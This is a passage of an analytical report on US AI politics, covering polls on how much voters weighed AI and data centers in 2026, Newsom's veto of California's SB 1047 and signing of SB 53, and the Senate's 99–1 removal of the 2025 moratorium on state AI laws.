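The same voter can contribute to both results without being inconsistent. A retired bus driver in Ohio, for example, might have a higher electricity bill and have read that a developer wants to build a data center nearby. On an exit poll form that lists several possible factors, the driver might mark the cost of living and corruption as crucial and data centers as major. If a pollster called the next day and asked for the one issue that decided the vote, the driver would say "prices." The driver would then be part of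 the 56% in the exit poll and also part of the 99% who did not name AI in the other survey.

The two figures differ for four reasons, and the biggest is probably the number of answers a voter may give. In the exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. With the 56% for data centers, these add up to 382%, so the average voter gave that rating to almost four of the five issues. Answers to a single-choice question must add up to 100%, so an issue that nearly everybody ranks third gets almost nothing.

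The exit poll figure also combines two levels of importance. Counting only the voters who said "crucial" cuts it from 56% to 23%.

Prompting also affects the results, as TrueDot found by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. Lundry argues that many people will give any factor some credit unless they can first say it did not matter. OpenAI had an interest in the lower figure, and a yes-or-no question may encourage some people to say no to finish sooner. But because the halves were assigned at random, the 24-point gap comes from the wording, whichever figure is closer to the truth.

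Blue Rose's results show a similar effect, though the firm doesn't mention it. In March 2026, 52% of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI. The second group should be smaller, since losing a job to AI is only one way to lose a job. Mentioning AI seems to have prompted worry that the general question did not.

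Some pollsters asked about AI, some about data centers, and some about both. The highest figures were for data centers.

| Type of question | Poll (2026) | Subject | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, one answer | Times/Siena, October | AI or data centers | under 0.5% | Hashim and colleagues |
| One answer | Cygnal, after the election | AI | 1% | Mills |
| One answer | Echelon Insights, July | AI | 2% | Puck |
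| One answer | Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI | 3% | Hashim and colleagues |
| One answer | NBC, October | AI data centers | 3% | Reason |
| One answer | TrueDot, October | Data centers | 3% | Lundry |
| Top two | Echelon Insights, July | AI | 4% | Puck |
| Top two | The Argument, May–June | AI | 6% | Jain |
| "Crucial" factor | NBC exit poll, November | Probably AI data centers | 23% | Lundry |
| "Extremely important" | Gallup, October | Data center construction | 30% | EconoTimes |
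| Influenced vote, after a yes-or-no question | TrueDot, October | Data centers | 33% | Lundry |
| Among the most important issues | AP-NORC, October | AI | 35% | EconoTimes |
| "Crucial" or "major" factor | NBC exit poll, November | Probably AI data centers | 56% | Lundry |
| Influenced vote "a lot" or "some" | TrueDot, October | Data centers | 57% | Lundry |

### How much of the concern is about safety

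A voter who names AI as a concern may be thinking of job losses, electricity bills, children's use of chatbots or human extinction. Only some of these worries are obvious reasons to support the testing and incident reporting that AI safety rules require.

Voters' concerns about data centers are mainly about utilities. When TrueDot asked what concerned voters most about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the power grid, 13% water use and 15% AI harms. If the 56% of voters in the exit poll who called data centers a crucial or major factor had the same mix of worries, about 8% of the electorate would have treated AI harms, by way of data centers, as a crucial or major factor. The same share of the 3% who ranked data centers first is about half a percent. Both figures are rough guesses. "AI harms" probably covers jobs and scams as well as catastrophes, which would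 make the share concerned about safety smaller. That share would be larger if people who are frightened of AI are more likely than others to vote on data centers.

Americans also became more concerned over the year about AI's effects on the environment, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

The Argument's survey allows a more direct estimate. It found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and that 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore ranked two other issues higher. The rest, about 2% of all voters, make up roughly a third of the 6% who put AI in their top two. The other two-thirds must have had a different concern about AI, or a lesser danger, in mind.

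This result is strange. Some of these people surely don't mean what they say, but others may take the risk of extinction seriously without listing it as a top concern. People who buy life insurance, similarly, rarely list their own death among the week's concerns. A voter may also see no candidate who would make extinction less likely.

Worry about jobs is much more widespread. In Blue Rose's surveys, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and 77% that AI would eliminate industries faster than new ones appeared. Another 69% expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. The public is therefore pessimistic about advanced AI, but it talks about work and money. In message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs and children likewise moved people more than messages about existential risk.

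These worries are hard to separate. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued in the discussion that Mills covered that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said the voters he met felt that the world was slipping out of their control, and that their anger wasn't about any one thing AI was doing. Similarly, TrueDot found that more voters said their vote was affected by politicians not listening (28%) than by the data centers themselves (23%). If Persily and Mamo are right, some people oppose local data centers because they oppose AI, and excluding everyone who mentions an electricity bill undercounts opposition to AI.

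Britschgi similarly argues that the low figures should be taken less literally. Voters dislike data centers mainly because of electricity prices, and the largest group in NBC's October poll named the cost of living as its top concern, so some people who voted on data centers appear in the poll as having voted on prices. This is plausible, but such voters give candidates little reason to support AI safety rules, because a candidate can satisfy them by promising to make data centers pay for their own power.

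### Whether AI became more important to voters

AI almost certainly became more important to voters in 2025 and 2026, though it started from close to zero. The best evidence is AI's rapid rise in Blue Rose's ranking, because the firm was comparing its own results over time. Hashim and colleagues say AI affected almost nobody's vote in 2024, and Britschgi says the same of data centers.

The single-choice polls of 2026 don't reliably show whether the rise continued. Polls found 2% of respondents choosing AI in July and 3% in October, but the October figures came from different pollsters, who worded the question differently. Times/Siena found under 0.5% that same month, and Cygnal found 1% in a later poll.

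AI became much more prominent in the news than in voters' priorities. Narrative Strategies (2026), a communications consultancy, surveyed 1,033 registered voters on June 19–22 and found that 48% had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs. But health care ranked above AI as a concern, by 13% to 4% in the following month's Echelon Insights survey (counting first and second choices) and by 69% to 35% in AP-NORC's October poll. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics is about public attention, and by mid-2026 most people had heard about AI, though few ranked it first.

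Voters' personal experience may matter more than news coverage. Jain and colleagues at The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where workers had already encountered the most AI. If that pattern holds, AI will become more important to voters as it affects more occupations, and their concern will mostly be about work.

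### The trouble with "most important problem"

Gallup has asked Americans since the 1930s to name the most important problem facing the country, and researchers often treat the answers as a measure of salience. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien criticized this practice in *On the salience of political issues* (2005) because an issue can matter a great deal to people without being a problem at the moment. Voters care about the economy in good years and bad, but they name it as the top problem mostly when it is doing badly. The share who name an issue therefore reflects both how much people care about it and how badly they think things are going.

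Gas prices ranked below AI in Blue Rose's list early in 2026. By October, Kiley and colleagues reported that worry about prices had increased, particularly for gas and energy. Drivers needed gas just as much in January, but its price had since changed.

Polls that ask for the country's most important problem probably understate how much voters care about AI safety, because, as Wlezien points out, an issue can be important without being a problem. Hardly anybody names drug safety, because regulators test medicines before sale and disasters are rare, but voters would object if a politician proposed ending the tests. The gravest dangers of AI lie mostly in the future, so a voter could consider them very important and still not call them a problem today. A serious accident could push AI up the rankings within weeks without changing voters' values.

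Jain compares this to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, but polls gave little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The comparison slightly overstates AI's potential to affect elections, because abortion already had large organizations on both sides and people who had based their votes on it for decades, while AI safety has few of either.

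Asking for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not remove the difficulty. Will Jennings and Wlezien compared the two wordings in a later article and found that people answered them in much the same way. Importance ratings better separate how much people care about an issue from how badly they think it is going, because respondents can rate something as important even when it is going well. However, these ratings also let respondents call everything important.

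### Which measure best predicts action

None of these questions predicts votes well. Importance ratings have the weaker record. Leeper and Robison found that people who rate an issue as important often give it no more weight when they choose a candidate, so AP-NORC's 35% does not show that a third of the electorate would vote on AI. Single-choice questions are a better guide to the size of an issue public, because someone who would abandon a candidate over AI is likely to name it when asked for one issue. They can still miss a voter who names prices but would reject any candidate they disagree with on AI.

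Even an accurate count of the voters who name AI as the top problem shows little about their political power. Hardly anyone names guns as the top problem either, yet the gun lobby could still influence Democratic senators. Hashim and colleagues quote a post by Brad Carson, who leads a network of political committees that favor AI safety rules, saying that politics means "stitching together intense voters." Carson has an interest in this view, but the arithmetic supports it. In a House district where 250,000 people vote, half a percent is 1,250 votes and 3% is 7,500, and either can decide a close race. The polls don't measure whether those people would cross party lines, or whether any organization tells them how their representative voted.

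Actions, and choices that resemble them, are better evidence. About 3% of people in the study by Battiston and colleagues signed a petition on AI and automation, which is near the top of the single-choice range and far below the share who had said they would sign. Hanretty and colleagues inferred an issue's importance from choices between candidates. Their method would be a fairer test than any question in the table if researchers applied it to AI rules and made the candidates differ by party as well. TrueDot's yes-or-no question is an easy step in that direction. Pew took another by asking about officials directly, and 61% of voters said they disliked elected officials who support building data centers in their area, while 8% liked them, according to Kiley and colleagues. Even among Republican voters, 44% disliked such officials and 14% liked them. Disliking an official is still far from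 voting against them, but officials can easily see from these results that supporting local data centers is the riskier position.

Congressional offices seem to have understood the rankings well. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reported an April survey in which senior congressional staff predicted the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living appeared on 93% of the lists, and AI or data centers on 6%, with almost no difference between Democratic and Republican staff. The staff were about right on how much voters cared about AI, whereas the state politicians in Broockman and Skovron's study were badly wrong about which side their constituents took on guns. Officials who ignored the majority on AI rules in the spring of 2026 therefore probably knew how few votes they were risking.

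## The 2024 presidential campaign and the veto of California's AI safety bill

AI was nearly absent from the 2024 presidential election. The television networks' exit poll asked voters which of five issues had mattered most, and AI was not an option. The choices were the state of democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration and foreign policy.

The parties differed on AI. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that, among other things, made developers of the most powerful AI models share their safety test results with the federal government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order as a hindrance to innovation, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office. But neither candidate campaigned much on AI. Kamala Harris raised it in the September debate as a race America had to win. According to *California Blinks*, from the San Francisco public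 broadcaster KQED, both candidates were seeking the support of Silicon Valley's most powerful figures.

The main fight over AI safety rules that year was in California. The legislature passed a safety bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it five weeks before the presidential election. A year later he signed a weaker one.

### What Senate Bill 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, and to versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) explained that this meant systems just beyond the leading models of the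 time.

Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill also required developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could cost a developer damages plus a penalty of up to 10% of what it had spent on computing power for training, or up to $10 million if it had spent $100 million.

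Wiener weakened the bill in August. The successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that he dropped a proposed regulatory division and the requirement that companies certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The AI company Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, Pluribus News reported. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 with 48 of its 80 members in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the Senate approved the amended version the next day.

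### What Californians told pollsters

Support for the bill ranged from 28% to 77%, depending mostly on how pollsters described it. The 77% figure comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which presented 800 likely voters in May with the case for safety testing and no objections. The 28% figure comes from an August poll by the firm Bold Decision. Its wording, printed in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), warned that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats." The bill's duties for developers would have applied to a startup only once it had spent $10 million adapting one of the largest models or $100 million training its own.

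Polls that gave both sides' arguments are more useful. The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favored the bill, found 59% in support and 20% opposed in July. In September, AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% in support and 25% opposed, with a majority of Republicans in favor. An opinion article in The Guardian acknowledged that opponents had dismissed the earlier favorable polls because sympathetic groups ran or paid for them. Ball's role in writing the questions partly answers that complaint.

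A majority probably favored the bill. But answers shifted by almost fifty points depending on the wording, which suggests that many respondents had no view of it until the pollster asked. In AIPI's July survey, a third were unsure whether Newsom should sign it.

Few likely voters in California named AI as the state's most important issue. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a nonpartisan research institute, polled them on October 7–15, just after the veto. In PPIC's *Californians and Their Government* (2024), 28% named the cost of living, the economy or jobs, 19% housing and 14% homelessness. AI did not have its own category, and all the answers too rare to have one added up to 8%.

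### Newsom's reasons and the lobbying

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's design. He argued that it regulated models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. It also did not consider whether a system was used for risky or trivial tasks. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and promised to work on legislation, but he wanted it based on better evidence about what AI systems could do.

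Newsom also raised competitiveness in the veto message, though less prominently. He noted near the start that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and later warned against curtailing innovation. He had been blunter at a conference two weeks earlier, saying "I want to maintain our dominance" while adding that he felt responsible for addressing the more extreme dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He meant California's dominance, and the veto message does not mention China.

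OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, copied to Newsom. It argued that federal rules would help America keep its advantage over China and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Its main argument was that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because they affect national security. Newsom rejected that argument, writing that California had a role and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

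Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives also urged a veto. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that they thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support such rules and feared the bill would harm developers who publish their models for anyone to modify. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called the bill ill-informed. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, points out that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a Newsom confidant as a lobbyist. According to the Los Angeles Times, Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, on this bill and dozens of other measures. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall.

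Supporters, including Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, also lobbied. Newsom said that a bill like this one "depends on who the last person on the call was." He did not mention voters, and the people on those calls were presumably executives, scientists and other politicians.

### Whether anyone paid a political price

Newsom's approval among likely voters fell from 51% in September 2024 to 47% in October, according to the trend tables in PPIC's *Californians and Their Government* (2025). The drop is weak evidence that the veto hurt him, because approval of the legislature, which had passed the bill, also fell, from 48% to 44%, and both changes are about the size of the sampling error. Newsom's approval had also been 47% in June. By February 2025 it had risen to 55%, which PPIC's *Californians’ Changing Views of Their Governor* (2025) attributed to his handling of the Los Angeles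 wildfires, a better state budget and the end of the election campaign.

Any loss of support from the veto would probably be too small to show up in an approval rating. In AIPI's July survey, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported the bill, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. That net gain of 22 points probably overstates the effect on votes, because only about one in fourteen of the people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition actually did. If the same share of Californians followed through, backing the bill would add about one and a half points, enough to matter only in a close race.

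Newsom was not running for office in 2024, and term limits barred him from running for governor again, so voters could punish him only in some future contest, such as a presidential primary. KQED reported speculation that, with such a contest in mind, he might not want to make enemies of people who were getting rich from AI. After the veto, the investor Marc Andreessen publicly thanked him for siding with economic growth over "safetyism."

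Six of the eight House Democrats who signed the letter supporting a veto ran again that November, as did Pelosi, and all seven won. Their wins are weak evidence of how voters viewed their position, because their seats were safe and they had faced their primaries in March, months before the dispute peaked.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. It had 60 days to do so under the rules in the Assembly's daily file (California State Assembly, 2024), and CalMatters records no attempt. One can infer little from this either, because California's legislators had not overridden any governor in more than forty years. Wiener's career continued after the defeat, and he ran for Congress in 2026 with help from AI safety groups.

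### Senate Bill 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited AI researchers to advise the state on rules. In their final report, in June 2025, they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, along these lines. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto and three months after the US Senate voted down an attempt to block state AI laws.

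| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
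| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

$1 million is a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. Still, SB 53 made California the first state with a law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and it legally requires companies to follow the plans they publish.

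Meanwhile, the industry kept making the competitiveness argument, with more emphasis on China. Seven weeks before the signing, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. The letter argued that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and would benefit from any burden on their American competitors. It asked California to accept commitments that a company had already made to the European Union or a federal agency in place of the state's own requirements. Newsom still signed the bill, although the argument may have helped to keep its requirements light.

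### Explanations for the veto

Newsom's objection to the design of SB 1047 deserves to be taken seriously, but part of it is inconsistent with his later signing of SB 53. In his veto message, he complained that SB 1047 singled out models by size and ignored how people used them. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and takes no more account of use. Wiener also told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while SB 1047 was going through the legislature, which is odd if a better design would have won Newsom's signature. By contrast, when Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that same season, he said he had offered amendments.

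The complaint that the bill could not adapt to new evidence is also doubtful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's core requirement was that companies write, publish and follow safety plans, and the bill's text required them to review those plans every year.

The differences between the two bills suggest that Newsom objected to how burdensome the duties were, especially the audits, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the larger penalties. He may have had good reasons. Kohler and Klaus note that some critics thought audits would make companies liable for departing from best practices that did not yet exist. Kohler and Klaus themselves considered the bill's standard of reasonable care less novel than its opponents claimed, since ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care.

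Newsom probably also believed what he said about innovation. He had been close to the technology industry since his years as mayor of San Francisco, and he had praised it long before anyone proposed SB 1047. But he did not always do what the industry wanted. In 2024 he signed 17 other AI bills, along with a law against addictive social media feeds for children that the industry's trade groups opposed. Parents notice what their children do on their phones, so the social media law is at least consistent with the idea that officials oppose industry more readily when voters are paying attention.

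Misjudging the public is a less likely explanation for the veto, because the favorable polls were widely available and the bill's sponsors had publicized a national one in which 80% of voters wanted Newsom to sign. Uncertainty about the technology may have mattered more. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that few people in Sacramento could predict the bill's effects, and that a veto may have looked safer because so many in the industry called the bill dangerous. This resembles the deference to technical expertise that Culpepper found in the politics of corporate takeovers. But the experts on the AI bill disagreed publicly, so Newsom had to choose which of them to defer to.

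Low salience therefore better explains why Newsom could veto the bill at little political risk than why he wanted to. It also did not stop the Assembly from passing the bill over the objections of the largest technology companies and senior members of the majority's own party. All 80 Assembly seats were up for election that November, while the governor could not run again, so the officials who had to face voters soonest sided with them. Bouton and colleagues' findings on the Senate might lead one to expect this, but a yes vote also carried little political risk for any legislator who guessed that Newsom would veto the bill.

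SB 53 then became law with no sign that voters had begun to care much more about AI. Its central requirement was to publish a safety plan, which the largest developers had already promised to do voluntarily.

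## The attempt to block state AI laws in 2025

While Wiener was working on SB 53 in the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The ban was a top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and the White House's technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The House passed it in May as part of the tax bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Hardly any voters were choosing candidates because of AI, so by the low-salience argument, the companies should have won easily.

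### A ban inside a budget bill

The ban, usually called the moratorium, was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 940-page bill containing most of President Trump's tax and spending plans. Its main sentence barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The ban defined AI broadly enough to cover facial recognition and state rules on hiring, housing and government benefits, as the Washington Examiner pointed out in *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

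The moratorium offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, and Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* called preemption without a replacement unprecedented. Hung (2026), in a law journal article, similarly distinguished the moratorium from a statute that displaces only conflicting rules, because it threatened to leave no room for local input.

In 2024, the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed blocking state AI laws, and Senator Cruz raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025. Supporters argued that Congress would use the ten-year block to write one national law, and that companies should not have to follow fifty different ones in the meantime. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz that it was hard to imagine how his company could comply with fifty sets of rules. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio said that AI "doesn't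 understand state borders" (Fortune, 2025). Supporters also argued that a patchwork of state laws was holding American firms back in competition with China.

That argument applies much better to a law like SB 1047 than to a law against robocalls or faked recordings of singers, but the moratorium covered all of them. It also did not require Congress to write the national law, and Congress had failed for years to pass a national law on online privacy.

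The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). Twelve days later, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who had voted for it, wrote that she had not known the bill contained the moratorium and would have voted against it. Her vote alone could have defeated the bill that day, although party leaders would probably have found another vote or removed the moratorium. Most of the opposition formed only after the House vote, according to *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* (Woolf). Until then, the moratorium had been an extreme case of quiet politics, since even some legislators who voted for it had not noticed it.

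### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority if its contents concern the budget. A plain ban on state laws might have failed that test. Cruz therefore renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and made it a condition of receiving more federal money for broadband. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

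People disagreed about how much money a state could lose under later drafts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the wording put the entire $42 billion broadband program at risk. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, written for The Verge, Nguyen describes the penalty as losing access to a new $500 million fund for AI development.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so they could lose only three votes. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were already opposed. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the most outspoken Republican critic, partly because the moratorium threatened her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

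On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, adds that Blackburn hoped Cruz would advance her child-safety bill.

Critics said that states still could not enforce an exempted law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That night LawAI, a legal research organization, said in a published analysis that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday.

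Two conservative activists also worked against the moratorium on Monday morning. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, hosts *War Room*, a show that tells its audience to call Republican legislators. Mike Davis, a lawyer close to the administration, persuaded him to devote the show to the moratorium, which they called "AI amnesty." Bannon called Blackburn and promised his audience's support if she backed out. She backed out publicly at 8 p.m. and an hour later filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the moratorium altogether.

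Blackburn, Hawley and Paul joined the Democrats, which split the Senate 50–50, and the amendment would have failed on a tie. Then Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, also backed it. Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement," and its supporters waited through the night for the president to say so publicly. Davis had urged Trump's staff to keep him out of it, and Trump made no statement. The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m.

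The 99–1 result greatly overstates how strongly the Senate opposed the moratorium. On Monday morning, lobbyists and staff on both sides expected the five-year version to pass, and four Republicans were enough to stop it. Others, including Cruz, voted to remove it once it was going to lose anyway. Arnold's account of Congress explains this well, since a senator gains nothing by voting on the record for a measure that will fail, and a future opponent can tell parents that the senator sided with chatbot companies.

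Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, two days after announcing his retirement. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, note that he opposed the entire budget bill, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, wrote that he was voting against every amendment on principle. These other reasons make his vote weak evidence that only a senator who would never face voters again could support the moratorium.

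### Who applied the pressure

Many of the opponents were state officials. Forty state attorneys general objected while the moratorium was still in the House, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts Prohibiting* (2025). Later, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter opposing it. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption* reports that the signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent.

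On June 27, 17 Republican governors asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the moratorium. Of the 53 Republican senators, 32 represented these governors' states, which are listed in Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). A Republican senator can't ignore a governor who shares the same party, donors and voters as easily as a liberal advocacy group. In their letter, Ivey, Dunleavy and the other governors supported the president's "vision of American AI dominance" but said only that it did not justify taking away states' power to protect people. So they accepted the goal of beating China, but not the claim that state laws stood in the way.

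These officials were also defending their own authority. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI and would not meet again for two years. State officials might have fought a federal takeover of insurance or fishing rules just as hard, so their letters are only partial evidence of concern about AI.

Child-safety groups told the most moving stories. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity." The music industry was less visible in the last days, but it had championed the ELVIS Act, and Blackburn talked about entertainers in her floor speech. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium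 Amendment* quotes objections to the compromise from labor, the Tech Oversight Project and the National Conference of State Legislatures. Cantwell's press release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists opponents from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

It is unclear who changed Blackburn's mind. Bannon and Davis claimed credit, and a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, supported their account. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her. The legal analysis and the calls arrived within hours of each other, and she may have needed both a reason to leave the deal and some assurance that she would not be alone.

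AI safety organizations did much of the organizing, but fear of catastrophe from advanced AI had little to do with the outcome. Mowshowitz, who worries about such a catastrophe, thought so at the time. Transformer guessed that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Blackburn's behavior supports that guess, because she was willing to accept a five-year ban on other AI laws as long as children and artists were protected.

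### How many people contacted Congress

Most Americans don't contact Congress in a given year. Neblo (2025) told a House subcommittee that 22% of adults in a survey said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. He put the true rate closer to one in seven, because people exaggerate their civic activity and active citizens are more likely to answer surveys. Congress still receives more than 81 million communications a year, according to Noveck (2025).

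The figures for messages about AI come from the campaigns that organized them, which have an interest in reporting high numbers. In June 2025, consumer and child-safety groups ran a joint drive against the moratorium. It had collected 25,000 signatures by June 4, according to Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025), and more than 60,000 two weeks later, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group that led a coalition of more than 140 organizations, counted everyone its campaigns had prompted to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies," which covers more than the moratorium. ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), gives its supporters tools for writing to officials.

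| Campaign | Size | Request | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer and child-safety groups, June 2025 | Over 60,000 people | Remove the moratorium | Removed | Common Sense Media |
| Demand Progress, to July 2025 | Over 100,000 people | Remove the moratorium, among other things | Removed | Demand Progress |
| *War Room* audience, June 30, 2025 | 3,000 people, 9,000 contacts | Remove the moratorium | Removed | Nguyen |
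| ControlAI, to 2026 | Over 195,000 messages | Ban superintelligence | No ban | ControlAI |

The same people may well appear in the first two rows, so adding the totals could count them twice. If Neblo's estimate is right, even 100,000 people are only about one in 400 of those who contact Congress in a year.

The smallest campaign may have had the most effect, because it came on the day senators were deciding. Noveck's total works out to roughly 400 communications a day for each member of Congress. If *War Room*'s listeners had spread their 9,000 contacts evenly over all 100 senators, each office would have received 90 in a day about a single clause, and Republican offices probably received more. That is more than the few dozen calls that changed legislators' votes in earlier experiments. The 3,000 callers are a good example of an issue public, although they probably cared more about the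 technology companies than about AI.

ControlAI's experience suggests that sending many messages does much less on its own. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* counts more than 160,000 messages that year from more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain, but most of the political results it lists are British. Over 110 British lawmakers supported the campaign, including about half of those the group briefed in person. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers won over only five to ten lawmakers, or at best one per thousand emails. Those lawmakers only signed a statement, which is much easier than voting for a law.

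### The defense bill

House Republicans tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, dates the first reports to November 17. Trump endorsed the idea the next day and called for "one Federal Standard." He had stayed silent during the July vote, but opponents could no longer hope that he would stay out of the dispute.

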